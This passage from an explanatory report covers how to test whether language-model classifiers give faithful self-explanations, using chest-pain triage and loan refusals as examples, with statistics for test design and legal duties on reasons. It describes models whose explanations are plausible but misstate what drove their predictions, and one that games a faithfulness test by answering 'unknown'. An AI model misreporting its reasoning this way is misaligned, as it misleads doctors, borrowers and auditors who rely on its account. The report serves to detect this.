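The question-answering test mostly measures whether the explanation is clear. A model can score well on the counterfactual test by following whatever text it receives, which doesn't show that its original explanation was faithful. The keyword test comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but a model can score well by answering "unknown" too readily, as Shailya and colleagues noticed with Meditron. Eleven of the twelve published faithfulness scores equal the average of the counterfactual and keyword scores alone, so the researchers appear to have left out the question-answering test.

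The results for Gemma, a small general-purpose model, show how much detail the final number conceals.

| Measure | Pain treatment | Biomedical research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual stability | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Contextual faithfulness | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| LExT | 0.36 | 0.69 |

On pain treatment, Gemma had the highest plausibility of the six models but scored zero on the test closest to faithfulness. A reader couldn't tell from its low LExT score of 0.36 alone that its explanations were convincing but weak in faithfulness.

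### Which uses need faithfulness

Two position papers from 2026 take different views of what a plausible explanation is worth. One of them, by Wang, proposes crediting a language model only with the strongest claim that the evidence supports. A model would get credit for prediction if its predictions are accurate, and for writing plausible reasons if its reasons are plausible. Before crediting it with explaining a decision, researchers would have to state what the explanation is meant to identify, rule out weaker interpretations (such as that the model is only a narrator), use evidence suited to that target, and limit the claim to the cases they tested.

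One objection is that people's explanations are often unreliable too. Wang agrees that they are, and mentions experiments in which researchers secretly altered the outcomes of people's choices, and the people then gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Wang sees this as a reason to check human explanations as well.

Wang writes about explanations of human decisions and warns that an explanation can be faithful to a model's computation but still wrong about the person. The standard also applies well to a risk classifier explaining its own predictions, where it is easier to meet because a tester can run the model on an edited record as often as necessary.

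Herrewijnen and colleagues put more weight on what people can do with an explanation, and suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical model might list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor would then decide. Such an explanation could help people notice an assumption or consider an alternative even if it didn't describe how the model reached its answer.

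They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that proposal. If an explanation mentions a drug interaction that a doctor had missed, the doctor can look it up and change the prescription, whether or not the interaction affected the model's prediction. Their warning is right for uses that depend on knowing what determined the prediction.

| Use of the explanation | Does it need to be faithful? |
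|---|---|
| Noticing that it misreports a finding in the record | No, because the doctor can check the record |
| Considering a diagnosis or risk that the doctor had overlooked | No, because the doctor can investigate it separately |
| Working out which new test result would change the label | Yes |
| Telling a refused borrower the main reasons for the refusal | Yes |
| Checking whether the classifier relies on gender or a shortcut | Yes |
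| Trusting the label because the stated reasons are good | Yes, unless those reasons justify the label by themselves |

The last use is probably the most common and the easiest to get wrong. If the explanation is a complete argument, as it can be for an LSAT question, a reader who has checked every step can accept the conclusion regardless of how the model reached it. But the stated reasons for a risk label usually don't fully establish it. A doctor who accepts HIGH because they agree that the ECG is abnormal is assuming that the label depends on the ECG.

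A doctor can spot a factual error in an explanation whether or not the explanation is faithful. For example, the explanation may cite a raised troponin level when the record shows a normal one. But the error may not have affected the prediction. To find out whether it did, someone would have to state the correct value clearly in the record and run the model again.

The benefit also depends on the doctor noticing the error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in a preregistered experiment that explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers, but inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce that reliance. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues seem to have been less alert to errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if its step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94% if the reasoning contained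 errors.

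## Designing a test for a safety-critical classifier

No single test covers every use of explanations that depends on faithfulness. Sun concludes that no one form of explanation or measure of its quality is enough for all applications. Evaluators should therefore start by writing down what people will do with the explanations.

### Matching the test to the use

| Use of the explanation | Test | Error the test would miss |
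|---|---|---|
| A clinician wants to know which finding would change this patient's label | Alter each finding in this patient's record and rerun it many times | A finding with a substitute elsewhere in the record, or one that nobody thought to alter |
| An auditor looks for a forbidden factor, such as gender | Swap the factor in many records, with a paraphrase of similar size as a control | Use of a proxy that the swap leaves in place, such as membership of a women's club |
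| A lender states its reasons for a refusal | Compute each factor's contribution and compare the results with the notice | Errors in the computed contributions |
| A doctor anticipates the label of a similar patient | Measure whether explanations improve such predictions | A rare exception hidden by a good average |
| An engineer corrects a step in the model's reasoning | Edit the step and let the model continue | A cause that shaped the reasoning but doesn't appear in it |
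| A hospital worries that the model copies a colleague's opinion | Plant an opinion and check whether the explanation admits its influence | Every other cause |

A clinician needs to know which findings caused the prediction for one patient, so explanations that were accurate on average for a thousand others are only weak evidence. The hospital's software could rerun that patient's record with each finding altered, which would show which findings affect the prediction without relying on the explanation.

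An auditor shouldn't rely on a classifier's explanations to find out what affects its decisions. If swapping an applicant's gender changes the decision, the classifier uses gender, even if the explanations don't mention it. The auditor needs the explanations only to check whether someone reading them would have noticed this.

A lender has to give reasons to every applicant it refuses, so it needs a method that works on each case. The safest design computes the reasons first and uses the language model only to put them into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on loan data. When the prompt supplied a ranking of the most important features, three commercial models almost always reproduced the right set of features. When the models had to work out the ranking themselves, their rankings generally agreed poorly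 with the computed one. The language models were explaining the predictions of two statistical models rather than their own, so this is only weak evidence about self-explanations, but it does support giving the language model the reasons.

One of those statistical models was a logistic regression, which computes the probability of default *p* from the applicant's features *xⱼ* and fixed weights *βⱼ*:

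ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β₀* + Σ *βⱼxⱼ*.

Each feature contributes exactly *βⱼxⱼ*, so no sampling is needed to estimate its contribution. But the baseline is zero, and unless the lender has rescaled the data, that might mean an applicant with no income, which is an odd standard of comparison.

### How many runs for one patient

For a classifier whose answers vary, the number of runs depends on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect. If the HIGH rate is *p* before an edit and *q* after it, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

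*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the edit has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For the chest-pain patient, who starts at 80%, the formula gives:

| Concept altered | HIGH rate afterwards | Runs needed per version |
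|---|---|---|
| Arrival by ambulance | 30% | 12 |
| ECG finding | 70% | 290 |
| Age | 75% | 1,090 |

The formula is rough for very small samples, so 20 runs would be safer than 12 for the ambulance. Large effects still take few runs to detect, and they are the ones most likely to hurt a patient.

No number of runs can prove that cholesterol has no effect at all. With 290 runs per version, the difference between the two HIGH rates would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the tester could rule out only effects larger than that.

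Testing many concepts produces false alarms. If ten concepts have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is around 40%. The tester can use a stricter threshold or retest every positive result with fresh runs.

### How many patients

More runs on one patient improve the estimate for that patient, but the tester needs many independent cases to estimate how often explanations mislead doctors about other patients.

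Suppose a tester checks 300 explanations and finds none that mislead. If the true rate of misleading explanations were *r*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. At *r* = 1% that chance is about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

A 1% bound on the failure rate may not be low enough. At a hospital that sees 20,000 patients with chest pain a year, doctors could still get up to 200 misleading explanations annually. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

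The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the patients the classifier will see. Ten edited versions of one record count as one case. It also assumes that the test detects every misleading explanation. If it detects only 80% of them, finding none in 300 cases puts the upper bound on their rate at about 1.25%.

Requiring zero failures will also reject some fairly good systems. A classifier whose explanations mislead in 0.5% of cases would get through a 300-case test without a failure only 22% of the time.

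### Missed dangers, rare classes and patient groups

An overall result mostly describes the common cases. In the loan data that Geng and colleagues used, borrowers who repaid outnumbered those who defaulted by 6.15 to 1, so a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 86% of the time and miss every default. A random sample of 300 loans would contain only about 42 defaults. If none of the 300 explanations were misleading, the test would bound the overall rate of misleading explanations at about 1%, but the rate for defaults at only about 7%.

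Dangerous cases that the classifier misses are rare even in a large sample. If 5% of chest-pain patients are having a heart attack and the classifier labels 10% of the patients having one LOW, a sample of 10,000 chest-pain patients contains only 50 missed heart attacks. In these cases, a convincing explanation can get a patient sent home despite a heart attack. A tester should look for them in stored records where the outcome is known, and report them separately.

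The same applies to groups of patients. If 15 of the 300 patients in a test came by taxi, a perfect result for those 15 is compatible with a failure rate of 18%. In *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) write that researchers recommend evaluation by subgroup but rarely do it. Their review covers diabetes, and they don't claim it is exhaustive, but there is little reason to expect subgroup evaluation to be more common in research on chest pain.

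### Testing the system that doctors will use

Test results apply to the particular prompt, model version and sampling settings used. Even small differences in the prompt can matter. When Geng and colleagues asked language models to restate a ranking, the prompt included whether the borrower had eventually repaid the loan, which no lender knows when deciding on an application. This probably made little difference to a copying task, but in a test of self-explanations it could completely change the reasons a model gives.

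The test has to use the same temperature as the hospital's deployed model, such as 0.7, because temperature can hide or exaggerate the effect of an edit. Suppose the model gives HIGH a probability of 80% for the original record and 60% for an edited one. At temperature 0, it picks the likelier answer each time, so it will answer HIGH for both versions and the edit will appear to have no effect. If the edit lowers the probability to 45% instead, the answer will switch to LOW in nearly every run.

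Vendors can update a model without telling the hospital, as Kishore and Navaneethan warn. A contract that fixes the version is the best protection. The hospital can also keep a set of test records, rerun them every week, and repeat the full evaluation if the HIGH rates or the cited reasons shift. If the hospital's software retrieves notes from the patient's file, the test has to include that step.

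### What the law requires of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (U.S. Code, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*) entitles applicants to a statement of the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that the statement must give the principal reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender can't just tell an applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

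The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, comes close to defining faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason or replace it with a plausible substitute, even if the applicant can't see how the real reason relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB's example of such a reason is the age of a car.

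In other ways the standard is looser than a researcher's. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant, so the list can be incomplete. The lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

These rules don't require a test of faithfulness or a particular method for choosing the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same applicant, and the law accepts either. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for debt and 15 for length of residence. If people near the pass mark average 20 and 22, debt has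 the larger shortfall (10 against 7). If all applicants average 24 and 32, length of residence does (17 against 14).

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but a language model reading an application doesn't provide these scores. A lender could use another method that gives substantially similar results, but if it only printed the model's own explanation, it would have no evidence that the reasons were accurate.

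These duties remain in force in late 2026, despite two changes. First, the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices, one of them about decisions based on complex algorithms. The duties come from the Act and the regulation, not from the circulars, and *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the American advocacy group the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the CFPB did not question the content of the guidance in its withdrawal notice. Second, the CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the three major changes concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the statement of reasons.

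*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

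It is unclear how useful this right is at present. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But according to *Article 113*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review includes credit assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 therefore seems to be formally in force, but a bank could argue that its system isn't legally high-risk yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules, and its recitals attribute this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

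Article 86 contains no test of faithfulness either. It also concerns the organisation's decision, which may differ from the model's prediction. A bank could truthfully explain that an officer weighed a risk score against the applicant's income and still not know what produced the score.

Some people already have a stronger right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a woman whose finances an algorithm had judged too unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. An invented explanation would not meet that standard, but the ruling, as BEUC describes it, doesn't specify how to detect one. BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86 but doesn't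 recommend a test of faithfulness.

### A plan for the chest-pain classifier

Suppose a hospital wants to show doctors the chest-pain classifier's label and explanation. Before testing, it fixes the prompt, model version and sampling settings, and defines failure. An explanation is misleading if changing some fact in the record would move the patient's HIGH rate by 30 percentage points or more, and the explanation doesn't give that fact as a reason. An explanation that mentions the fact but denies its influence is also misleading.

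The tester takes stored records and makes eight versions of each:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original record | Gives the starting HIGH rate |
| ECG finding replaced | Tests a cited reason |
| Age replaced | Tests a cited reason |
| Cholesterol replaced | Tests a cited reason |
| ECG finding and age both replaced | Shows whether either one was enough by itself |
| Ambulance changed to taxi, or the reverse | Tests an administrative detail |
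| Referring doctor's opinion added, against the usual label | Plants a realistic cue |
| Original record reworded, with as many words changed as in the largest edit | Controls for wording |

A real record would contain more facts and need more versions. The model answers each version 50 times, for 400 runs per patient. The tester draws one explanation at random from the runs on the original version, because a doctor would see only one. The tester also draws one from the runs in which the model followed the planted opinion. Two reviewers who don't know the results record which facts each explanation gives as reasons.

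Next, the tester flags every edit that moved the HIGH rate by at least 20 points. This threshold is lower than 30 because random variation could make a serious effect look smaller. An edit that lowers the true rate from 80% to 50% would be flagged about 89% of the time, and one that leaves it at 80% about 2% of the time. The tester then reruns both versions of each flagged case 200 times. An effect is confirmed if it reaches 20 points again and clearly exceeds the effect of rewording. The test will also catch some effects slightly below 30 points, which is a reasonable error for a safety test.

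The hospital needs separate samples for the groups that a random sample would barely include:

| Sample | Patients | 95% bound if no explanation misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients with chest pain | 300 | 1% |
| Heart attacks that the classifier labelled LOW | 60 | 5% |
| Patients who didn't come by ambulance | 150 | 2% |
| Patients over 80 | 150 | 2% |

The screening misses some serious effects, so the first bound rises to about 1.1% and the others rise in proportion. The four samples need 264,000 runs, plus those for confirmation. That is a lot, but AlMarri and colleagues estimated five times as many for their study of financial predictions. Finding the 60 missed heart attacks will probably be harder than doing the runs. If the classifier misses 5% of heart attacks, the hospital will have to search 1,200 heart-attack records to find them.

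In the last part of the plan, doctors see one patient's label, with or without the explanation, and predict the label of a similar patient. Detecting an improvement from 75% to 85% correct takes about 250 predictions in each condition, and somewhat more if each doctor makes many of them. Some pairs of patients should differ only in how the patient arrived, and the hospital should report the results for those pairs separately.

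The hospital also sets its stopping rules in advance. If it confirms even one misleading explanation in any sample, it won't show explanations to doctors. It might still use the labels alone if they are accurate and depend on sensible medical facts. If it confirms that the way a patient arrived has an effect of 30 points or more, it won't deploy the classifier at all, even if every explanation mentions the patient's arrival, because a patient's need for care doesn't depend on how they got to the hospital.

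The invented classifier would fail both rules almost immediately because arrival by ambulance has a 50-point effect. With 50 runs of each version, the chance of missing that effect is less than one in a thousand. The hospital could remove the mode of arrival from the prompt and repeat the test, but it would need new patients. It would also have to check the notes for phrases that could still reveal how the patient arrived, such as "paramedics gave aspirin".
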